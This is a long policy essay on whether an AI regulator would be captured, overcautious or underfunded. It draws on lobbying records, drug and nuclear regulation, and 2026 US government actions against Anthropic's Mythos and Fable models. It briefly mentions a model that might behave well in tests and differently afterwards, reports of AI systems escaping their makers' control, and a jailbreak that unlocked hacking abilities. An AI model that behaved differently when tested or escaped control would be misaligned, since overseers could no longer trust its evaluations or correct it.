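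A reader of Hyperdimensional raised a different difficulty. If there is no agency when an AI scandal breaks, politicians will write a new law in a panic. It will probably be broader and worse, and leave officials with the same bad incentives. Professions can also go straight to the legislature. Ball himself cites a Nevada bill that would require a licensed professional to review AI work of the kind the profession sells. He accepts that such fights will happen under any system, but objects that a central regulator would give every threatened group a single place to apply pressure.

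### Security agencies

Military and intelligence agencies might want to use the best models before anyone else, or to keep some capabilities for themselves. They differ from the other possible captors because a president can order a civilian regulator to give way to them. They would also have a respectable reason to be involved, since the government could test models for national-security risks before release. Ball lists this testing as a useful safeguard, but it would also give an agency early access.

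There is a precedent at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which now houses the federal centre for testing AI models. In 2006, NIST approved a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG for use in encryption. In 2007, cryptographers showed that whoever had chosen its constants could have kept a secret key for predicting its output. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 indicated that the National Security Agency had written the standard and pushed it through. NIST withdrew it in 2014.

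The NIST case comes close to passing all three parts of the test. NIST was supposed to publish secure standards, it published one that the public had reason to distrust, and the documents suggest who wanted it. But this became known only after seven years, through a leak. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic in early 2026 is weaker evidence, because it was about what the military could do with a model, not whether others could have it.

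### The fight over SB 1047

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, as did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator, even though the bill could have given the leading labs a barrier to rivals. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, supported it alongside safety groups and the actors' union. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

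The changes Anthropic requested show why the first part of the test matters. The company, which the bill would have regulated, wanted to remove the Frontier Model Division and to limit the state's power to sue over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. The legislature did much of what it asked. Someone who wanted an active regulator could call that capture. But Ball had feared that interest groups could use the Division as a tool, and on his view removing it served the public.

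The governor's veto is also hard to classify. He objected that a bill aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Some opponents had an obvious financial interest, but others, such as Congresswoman Nancy Pelosi, were not developers. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose start-up had taken money from Andreessen Horowitz, also argued against the bill. Lobbying may have changed the outcome, but the public record doesn't show that the governor would otherwise have signed.

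The record is clearer for another California bill, which proposed to make developers disclose their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces how it changed. Early amendments replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary". After lobbyists raised further objections, the Senate added exemptions, allowed companies to report the amount of data in general ranges and confined the bill to generative AI. Amendments that repeatedly follow the industry's complaints are decent evidence for the third part of the test. They don't settle the second part, since at least one exemption, for systems that operate aircraft, may well have been sensible.

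### Europe's AI Act

The European Union passed a broad AI law, and companies worked hard to narrow it. One expert told Wei and colleagues that 77 percent of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials registered in 2023 were with industry. Companies sought a wide exemption for open-source models and a higher threshold for the strictest duties. Cédric O, a former French minister who had joined the French developer Mistral, lobbied for a provision that would have spared the company.

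The companies got only part of what they wanted. The final Act gives open-source models some relief, but imposes duties on general-purpose models and extra duties on the most powerful ones. A code of practice then explained how developers could comply. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) say in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that successive drafts weakened the code until protections for human rights became optional. Yet Meta refused to sign the finished code in July 2025, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. The companies had more success in delaying the rules. Birhane and colleagues say the Commission uncritically adopted the industry's call to "simplify" the law, and The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

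Birhane and colleagues also tried to map capture more widely. They read 100 news articles and found 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms, from lobbying to "playing victim". The total is weak evidence of how often capture occurs, and they state that they did not set out to measure that. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had already selected as relevant, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around three AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group but only 3 percent of the second. Two people labelled each article separately before agreeing on final labels, and for 35 of the 100 articles their initial labels had no mechanism in common. Companies also do many of the things counted as mechanisms, such as exaggerating what a product can do, whether or not any policy changes.

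### When capture leaves no rule behind

Safety advocates can use this record against the sceptics. Much of the AI industry has lobbied to stop or weaken binding rules, so its influence may result in a lack of regulation. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, and note that most of the alarm about capture in recent decades has concerned this kind rather than Stigler's. Most of the experts in the study by Wei and colleagues also worried about weak rules or none at all, but most thought that American AI policy wasn't captured as of early 2024.

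Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, is a standard method of corrosive capture. Carpenter and Moss give the example of federal bank regulators who, in the 1990s and early 2000s, exempted the banks they supervised from state mortgage laws. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI rules, and in May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, publicly argued against the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

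In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a proposal that Congress could pass. Birhane and colleagues describe the order as a ban on state AI regulation, but a president can't repeal a state's laws.

Federal preemption of state AI rules isn't always a sign of capture. In 2024 Ball co-wrote a proposal for a federal law to stop states from regulating AI models, because he expected interest groups to abuse state rules. Fifty different sets of rules could also be worse for the public than one good set. A preemption law looks most like corrosive capture if it cancels state protections without replacing them. Even then, Carpenter and Moss think deregulation by elected legislators is less likely to meet their definition of capture than deregulation by an agency, because voters can punish legislators.

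Both sides tried to influence those voters in 2026. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 and called for a single national law. Meta funded groups of its own. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic could be a bootlegger too, since it is a leading lab that might do better than its rivals under the rules it wants.

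The news outlet Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), judged that the industry's groups did poorly in the midterm elections and the pro-safety groups did well, but that AI had decided few races. The results are therefore only modest evidence that money can't buy AI policy. Money may also influence politicians before anyone votes. One expert in the study by Wei and colleagues said that when Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates, many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

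Corrosive capture weakens the sceptics' conclusion more than their premise. If companies can bend an agency, they can probably also bend a legislature that is deciding whether to create one, so the absence of a regulator may itself be a result of lobbying. But a safety advocate who blames lobbyists for every failed bill must also explain why the same lobbyists wouldn't later capture the agency. Mancur Olson's logic suggests that the agency would be easier to influence, because few people follow the fourth draft of a testing standard, while a national election draws attention to AI.

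Nobody can directly check whether an AI regulator would be captured, because the United States has never had an agency with general powers over AI developers. The record so far consists of bills, comments, lawsuits and elections, which don't show how officials would treat companies they dealt with every week for ten years. Even a long record may not be enough to prove capture. Carpenter and Moss think the best American candidate for proven capture is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airlines' entry to the market for decades before Congress abolished it, but they still find the evidence for the third part of the test incomplete. At a Senate hearing in 1975, a Justice Department official blamed the board's broad discretion, which it had used to favour the airlines. Readers can check whether an AI bill grants similarly broad discretion before the agency has any staff.

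## How to check whether a regulator would be incompetent or too cautious

An agency can avoid capture and still regulate badly. It may refuse products that would do more good than harm, or it may lack the staff to tell which products those are. Excess caution comes mostly from how people blame officials. Incompetence comes from low pay, small budgets and vague instructions, so checking for it requires different evidence.

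### Why an approver tends to refuse

Under preapproval, a developer may release a model only after officials approve it. Officials who approve a harmful model will face its victims, the press and a hearing in Congress, but they will get far fewer complaints if they refuse a good one, because the people it would have helped seldom find out. The Cato Institute, writing about state AI laws, describes this loss as the "projects, products, and innovations that never materialize".

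In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), delayed approval of the sedative thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies, nearly all of them outside the United States. President Kennedy gave her a medal, but reviewers get no such public recognition for approving a good drug a year early.

Suppose that an AI model, if it is safe, will bring the public $5 billion more in benefits if it comes out now instead of next year. If it is dangerous, it will do $100 billion of damage. Let *p* be the chance that it is dangerous. The public gains from release if

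(1 − *p*) × 5 > *p* × 100

which is true when *p* is below 4.8 percent. Now suppose the official who decides takes full blame for the damage but only a tenth of the blame for lost benefits. The official compares (1 − *p*) × 0.5 with *p* × 100, and refuses whenever *p* is above 0.5 percent. A model with a 2 percent chance of being dangerous would bring a net gain of 0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 100 = $2.9 billion on average, but the official will refuse it.

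The bias matters less when the possible damage is larger. At $10 trillion of damage, the public's threshold falls to 0.05 percent, and nobody should release a model with a 2 percent chance of doing that much harm. The bias can also reverse, because an official can lose a job and a reputation only once. If blame stops growing at $100 billion of damage, the official's threshold stays at 0.5 percent, which is ten times too lenient. The official would release a model with a 0.3 percent chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, although the expected damage of $30 billion is six times the benefit. The same agency could therefore be too strict about ordinary harms and too relaxed about the largest ones, where Tabarrok expects officials to neglect the danger.

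Refusals also attract more blame when the losers are organised. AIDS patients demonstrated outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988, and the agency created faster routes to approval. AI developers are organised too. In *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, Ball explained that they recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive. An official who held up a leading model would get complaints from its developer, though perhaps not from the small firms and patients who might have used it.

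Ball gave a reason to expect refusals that doesn't depend on blame. After the government's June 2026 order against an Anthropic model, he argued that officials would keep answering "no" because they had no standard for deciding that a model was safe. A published standard would solve this, but he doubted the administration had the expertise to write a good one soon.

### Nuclear power, drugs and environmental review

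Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) quotes the writer J. Storrs Hall's claim that "regulation clobbered the learning curve" for nuclear power. The learning curve refers to the way most technologies get cheaper as companies gain experience. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compares 349 reactors in seven countries. American costs rose steeply, but costs elsewhere often rose much less, and in South Korea they fell, so the technology did not make the American increase inevitable.

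Regulation explains only part of that increase. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers. Safety rules can add to those costs, but so can bad management. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the owners applied in 2008 for a licence for two new reactors and received it in 2012. The first reactor didn't enter service until 2023, and the project cost more than twice its original budget.

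Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels. If reactors had been cheaper, nuclear power would probably have prevented many more, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no duty to count such deaths. In 2024 Congress told the commission to revise its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

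Drug approval offers better evidence about delay. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a new drug worked before they sold it. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 42 a year before the law to 16 a year after it. The number of new drugs also fell in other countries in the 1960s, so the law probably didn't cause the whole decline.

A later reform gives a cleaner test. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that the FDA approved in this period and later withdrew as unsafe. By these estimates, the earlier delays had done more harm than good. But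 a larger staff did much to shorten them, which counts against keeping a cautious agency small. The deadlines also had a drawback. Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later.

The FDA can also be too strict for some diseases and too lenient for others. Its usual statistical standard allows a 2.5 percent chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) weighed the harm of approving ineffective drugs against the harm of rejecting effective ones. They recommended allowing a 24 to 28 percent chance for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, but less than 2 percent for prostate cancer.

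Tabarrok's main precedent is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they build or permit it. The White House's environmental council reported in 2020 that a full study took four and a half years on average. Bennon and Wilson (2023) examined 355 large energy and transport projects that had completed a full study, and found that opponents had sued over nearly two-thirds of the solar projects and half of the pipelines. This supports Tabarrok's complaint that the law now obstructs clean energy, although many solar farms are on private land and never need a federal study.

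Tabarrok also says that safety advocates want to require permits for AI models the way NEPA does for construction. But NEPA doesn't give its administrators a veto. An agency may choose a harmful project as long as it has studied the harm properly, and opponents can ask a court to decide whether it has. NEPA therefore better illustrates the risk of paperwork that anyone can challenge than the risk of an overcautious regulator.

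### Clean air, ozone, lead and aviation

The first regulation on tlevin's list of successes is the Clean Air Act. In 1997, the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the law had brought $22 trillion in benefits from 1970 to 1990 and cost about $0.5 trillion. The agency was evaluating its own work. The economist Michael Greenstone also found that counties under the strictest rules lost about 590,000 jobs over 15 years compared with other counties. But even if the agency exaggerated the benefits fortyfold, they would still exceed its estimate of the costs.

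Scientists could check compliance with the ban on CFCs by measuring the gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were rising even though countries had reported almost no production. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, the ozone layer over most of the world should recover to its 1980 level by about 2040.

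Removing lead from petrol measurably lowered the amount of lead in people's blood. Pirkle and colleagues (1994), in *The Decline in Blood Lead Levels in the United States*, reported that the average level fell by 78 percent between the late 1970s and about 1990. But officials had also allowed leaded petrol when they should have stopped it. Workers died making the additive in 1924, yet an official committee found no good reason to ban it, and federal limits didn't begin until the 1970s.

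Hall thinks regulation held back aviation as well, but flying has become much safer. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety*, calculated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide from 1968 to 1977, and one for every 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022. Better engines and the airlines' fear of losing customers explain part of the improvement. Public crash investigations and confidential reports from pilots also helped everyone learn from mistakes. The system can still fail. American regulators let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and grounded it only after two crashes had killed 346 people.

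These cases help identify the conditions that make regulation more likely to succeed. They can't show how often it succeeds, because each side picked the cases that suited it.

| | What officials can measure | How mistakes come to light | When the job is done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in petrol | Lead in fuel and blood | Blood tests | No lead in fuel |
| CFCs | Production and gas in the air | Worldwide air samples | No production |
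| Clean Air Act | Pollutants in the air | Monitors and health records | Air meets a published limit |
| Aviation | Crashes and near misses | Public investigations | Aircraft passes listed tests |
| Drug approval | Effects in trials | Reports of side effects, but few signs of lost benefits | Trials show benefit and acceptable risk |
| Nuclear power | Radiation doses | Very rare serious accidents | Doses "as low as reasonably achievable" |
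| NEPA | Completeness of a study | Lawsuits | No fixed point |
| Frontier AI | Some dangerous abilities | Quickly for small attacks, perhaps never for extinction | No agreed standard |

The final column separates the successes from the failures best. Nuclear regulators can measure radiation precisely, but if a plant can always reduce the dose a little further, nobody knows when it is low enough. An instruction to "make sure this model is safe" has the same problem. A rule about one measurable ability, such as how much a model helps with a known kind of cyberattack, would be more like the limit on lead. AI is also like CFCs in that only a few companies make the most powerful models, which makes regulation easier. But CFC manufacturers found substitutes, while AI developers have no equally profitable substitute for a more capable model.

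### An FDA for AI

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, asked whether drug-style approval would suit frontier models. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run tests and a regulator uses the results to decide whether it may take the next step. Because the regulator can refuse, a company will test more than it otherwise would, and if it expects to return with another product, it has a reason to behave well. Most of the expense comes from the tests, not the official decision.

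Drug approval works partly because a drug is one molecule, so what doctors learn from thousands of patients applies to the next person who takes it. Developers and customers can change an AI model by training it further or connecting it to other software, so it is hard to say when it becomes a new product or whether the old test results still apply. Thieves could also steal and use a model that its developer never released, whereas a failed drug does no harm if it isn't sold. A regulator might therefore have to approve the training of a model as well as its sale.

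AI is also harder to test than drugs. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage and can estimate how often it will occur, but nobody has comparable statistics for AI catastrophes. Financial regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis but didn't imagine a severe enough fall in house prices, and people who test AI can also miss dangers they haven't thought of. Training might even produce a model that behaves well in tests and differently afterwards.

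A regulator would also have to see what companies were doing. Carpenter and Ezell note that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that no similar oversight exists for AI. Even the FDA struggles once a drug is on sale. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

Carpenter and Ezell still think approval could work one day. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data-centre operators could detect it, and high costs may keep the number of developers manageable. American drug law began in 1906 with the power to inspect products and remove them from sale. As the science of testing improved, the law required approval before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962. AI rules could likewise begin with registration and reporting.

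Carpenter and Ezell's analysis supports the sceptics' case against preapproval now, but it gives no reason to reject lighter rules. The research didn't come from industry, and Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, supported it. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge a weakness in the gradual approach, which is that a society can't learn from a catastrophe it doesn't survive. Drug regulation also had most of a century to develop.

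### Broughel's case against precaution

An approval system puts the burden of proof on the company, which is the central idea of the precautionary principle. Some legislators want to apply that principle to AI. Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* describes a Hawaii bill that would have required innovators to show that their technology did no harm.

In *Rules for Robots*, a 2023 paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, the economist James Broughel replies that caution also harms people. Scientists engineered golden rice to prevent vitamin A deficiency, and by some estimates European rules on modified crops delayed it by as much as ten years. Cass Sunstein, quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, calls the precautionary principle "incoherent" because the regulation it recommends can also cause harm.

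Broughel accepts that AI might pose an existential risk. But he warns that a ban could stop careful developers and leave the field to rogue states and terrorists. He also argues that economic growth makes a society better able to cope with dangers of every kind, including unforeseen ones. He calls this strategy resilience and thinks it should be the default instead of prevention.

To support this default, Broughel lists eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that at least matches people at a wide range of tasks. He judges resilience best in four and prevention clearly best in none, while either might be best in the other four. This count gives every scenario equal weight, however likely or terrible it is. Resilience is best by definition in its four scenarios, because the technology is impossible or harmless in two of them and prevention can't work in the other two.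 In every scenario where the danger is real and prevention is possible, Broughel leaves the answer open. He also concedes that strict controls make sense when harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, and gives the example of software that would make dangerous pathogens easy to produce.

Precaution can mean setting conditions on a technology instead of banning it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, suggests asking how and under what conditions people should use a technology, as well as whether to allow it. Broughel would reply that conditions also need evidence. He wants advocates of regulation to demonstrate that a problem exists before regulators act. That is reasonable for biased hiring software, but nobody can demonstrate an extinction before it happens.

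The weakest step in Broughel's argument is his advice to wait for risks to emerge. He admits that this may not work for existential risks, but presumes that "there will be early signs of problems". Waiting also requires somebody who can recognise those signs and has the power to respond. The deaths among lead workers in 1924 were early signs, and the government took half a century to act. Warnings about AI have begun to appear too. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), President Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact in September 2026, in response to reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. As of November, the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies.

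### Pay, staff and disruption

The obvious candidate in the United States is NIST's AI testing centre. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models that companies submit voluntarily. Congress has never set out the centre's duties in law, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out.

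In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre. It replaced him with Chris Fall before Burns had finished joining, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall resigned in July after three months. In between, officials told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Ball wrote that the staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the spring's security crisis and couldn't communicate with other agencies.

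In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials at the US government's AI testing centre would answer to White House advisers. Some critics worry that politicians will alter or bury the centre's findings, while others hope the move will bring it influence and money. The centre still had no permanent head in November.

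The centre receives about $10 million a year. In June, a House committee voted unanimously to establish it in law and authorise $20 million a year. Congressman Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million. He withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap on how many "critical technical experts" it could hire. A body of this size could run useful tests, but it couldn't watch AI companies as closely as bank examiners watch banks.

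The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips, has a more definite task and a larger budget, about $191 million in the 2024 fiscal year for all controlled exports. Smugglers still get chips past it. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that they took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, a range so wide that it suggests nobody knows the size of the trade well. The bureau had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia.

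Britain has done better at hiring. Its AI Security Institute has roughly eight times the American centre's budget. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000, or about $195,000, and that many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages to join. That limit nearly matches the top of the ordinary American federal pay scale in 2025, so higher pay can't be the main reason for Britain's success. The institute can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, and its mission probably helps. But Fudzilla's *UK’s AI ‘hit squad’ can’t hire enough staff* (2025) reports that a different British government unit, which builds AI tools for the civil service, spent only £5 million of its £12 million budget in 2024–25, mainly because it hired so slowly.

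The institute's hiring disproves the claim that governments can't attract AI experts, but it doesn't show that those experts would regulate well. The institute has no regulatory power, receives no information about how companies train their best models, and can't be blamed for approving a release because it has no power to refuse one.

Its success may also be fragile. Oliver Sourbut, who worked there, told Tabarrok in 2024 that the institute had many smart people who took misuse and misalignment seriously, but that the situation felt "contingent and precious". In the same discussion, David Mathers argued that governments could take safety seriously, citing the American institute, where Biden's commerce secretary had just given a senior post to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Two years later, a different administration had ordered the American institute to stop publishing.

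## What government does when there is no AI statute

In the spring of 2026, the White House began deciding who could use the most capable AI models, although no statute gave it that role. The federal testing centre was reportedly under a stop-work order at the time. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, but Congress has never set out when officials may block a model or what a developer must show to get it back on the market. Federal officials instead used laws about military suppliers and exports, and sometimes asked developers to cooperate voluntarily.

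The events of 2026 suggest that an AI statute should be compared with whatever officials improvise without one. People who oppose a statute because they distrust officials tend to compare it instead with a market that officials leave alone.

### The supply-chain designation

The federal government penalised Anthropic twice for refusing to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that President Trump told all federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models. In early March, the supply-chain designation also barred defence contractors from using the models in government work. OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted the Pentagon's terms, which allowed any lawful use.

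The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic's suits in two federal courts, filed on March 9, had opposite results. A judge in California stopped the government from enforcing its ban while the case continued, and in August the court ruled that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 an appeals court upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic sought a rehearing on October 13, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

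Any company that can update its models has some influence over them, so the court's reasoning could also apply to Anthropic's competitors. The government also didn't act as if the danger were urgent. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* relayed reports from the spring that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies use Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. Staff at the National Security Agency (NSA) were already testing it and were impressed by how quickly it searched for security flaws.

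### Mythos and the voluntary order

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and kept it off general sale because of its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access so they could secure their own software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding them.

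Around the end of April, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to the model. According to Transformer's summary of a Wall Street Journal story, officials feared that its abilities would reach the wrong people and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve more customers as well as the government. The second concern was about the government's own access and had little to do with public safety. The White House had no specific authority to block the expansion and no threshold for deciding when to do so. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but it was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Ball called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

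In May, Trump withdrew an order on AI testing just before he was due to sign it. According to the Hoover Institution, he said it "could've been a blocker" to American AI development. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model before release. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, cut this to 30 days and set up a voluntary programme for sharing models with the government. The law firm Paul, Weiss pointed out that the benchmarks for deciding which models qualify will be classified and so may never become public. Under Section 3(c), the programme cannot be read as a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

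Analysts disagreed about how voluntary the programme would be. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* described the administration as still reluctant to regulate AI. A LessWrong post, *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, argued that the order amounted to compulsory licensing because no sensible developer would stay out. Ball agreed with the post. Events soon supported this interpretation, although officials used a different legal power for enforcement.

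### The June 12 directive

On June 9 Anthropic launched two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 went to a limited group of customers, while Fable 5 was available to everyone and had safeguards to keep users from accessing Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic didn't wait for the government's testing programme, which officials had until July to create.

On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive requiring it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no way to check which customers were American, so it switched off both models for everyone.

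Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials had told the company they had learned of a "jailbreak", a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the White House acted after hearing concerns from Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, which is a large investor in Anthropic.

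Kahn reported Anthropic's reply that this jailbreak unlocked the hacking abilities in only one specific instance. Anthropic believed the same technique would unlock similar abilities in models the government had left alone, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases by frontier developers. A White House spokesman defended the directive to Axios as part of an effort to "balance" innovation and national security.

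Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) identified this as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Export controls let officials act quickly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the usual requirements for public comment and from the ordinary route for challenging an agency in court, though a company can still bring a constitutional claim. Four days later, Ball complained in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that there was no text to analyse. Outsiders couldn't tell which officials had made the decision, how serious the jailbreak was, or how precisely anyone had explained the problem to Anthropic before the letter arrived.

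The directive also contradicted the government's policy on its own use of AI. On June 5 the White House had issued a national-security memorandum to ensure that no company could disable an AI system that American forces depend on. A week later, as Just Security pointed out, the government made Anthropic cut off allied governments, many of which were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country relying on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight".

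The government lifted the directive on June 30, after 18 days. *Locked Down*, by the policy analyst Anton Leicht, describes agonising rounds of negotiation in which Anthropic had to demonstrate its classifiers, the software that detects dangerous requests so that Fable can refuse them, until officials were satisfied. Later that summer, officials finished the framework that the June order required but refused to publish it, so other developers can't look up how good their classifiers must be. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called the result de facto licensing that is voluntary "in name only". In November, Anthropic released newer versions of both models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

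### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had a better relationship with the administration and had accepted the Pentagon's terms, but it too had to wait. According to Ball's essay *What Should Be Done* on Hyperdimensional, by June 26 it appeared to be offering GPT-5.6 only to a small set of American companies, at the government's request. This time officials did not need an export-control directive. Leicht thinks developers comply with such requests partly because they fear what the administration would do if they refused, and partly because their own products increasingly alarm them.

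Companies can find a government request harder to challenge than an order. Anthropic could take the supply-chain designation to court because the Pentagon had made a formal decision under a statute, but OpenAI had no comparable document to challenge. Leicht expects delay to become the usual method once the NSA sees every model first. Officials won't need to forbid a release if they can delay it by taking longer to run tests and return calls.

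Ball predicted on June 26 that the government would keep refusing general releases until it had some safety standard. Four days later, the government let Fable 5 back on the market without having finished a standard. In November, OpenAI also introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. The government's improvised control has therefore been less restrictive than Ball feared, but no more predictable.

### Who provoked the crackdown

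Marc Andreessen and others in the industry blamed the government's response on the people who had warned about AI risk. They reasoned that if Anthropic tells everyone its model is too dangerous to sell, officials will eventually treat it as a weapon. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, wrote that Anthropic had supplied "the legal predicate" itself "and called it a brand". Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed "ridiculous fear mongering" by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Two days before the directive, Amodei had published an essay presenting Mythos as the leading example of AI's threat to national security and calling for mandatory testing by outsiders.

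Ball replied that the "fundamental reality of AI progress" had driven the government's actions, regardless of what anyone had said. He added that people in AI policy had spent about three years warning officials about the risks so that they wouldn't overreact when the risks arrived. Some officials dismissed those warnings. A draft executive order leaked in late 2025 called catastrophic AI risk a "purely speculative suspicion".

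The treatment of GPT-5.5 counts against Ball's explanation. David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, argued in the spring that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos, and praised OpenAI for making it widely available. If capability alone had driven the government, it should have restricted both models. Something particular to Anthropic also mattered, but it could have been the company's feud with the administration as easily as its warnings.

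Officials' decision to hold back GPT-5.6 is evidence against Andreessen's explanation, because OpenAI had not spent the spring describing its products as a threat to national security. But the government had already set a precedent with Anthropic two weeks earlier, which weakens that evidence. Better evidence comes from people who had no reason to repeat Anthropic's marketing. Lawfare reported that major companies with early access to Mythos warned that it could undermine the security of critical infrastructure. Leicht traced Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement to small banks that worried about cyberattacks.

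Anthropic's warnings probably affected which company the government singled out and how soon. Silence is much less likely to have kept the government from getting involved, because banks and infrastructure companies would still have noticed what the models could do. It would also have given defenders less time to repair their software before criminals obtained similar tools.

### How Ball's emphasis changed

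Before these events, Ball opposed nearly all AI regulation in *Before Leviathan Wakes*, but he urged fellow libertarians to help define the state's role before the security agencies did it for them. When he published *Leviathan Waking* on June 16, he thought the agencies had begun defining that role.

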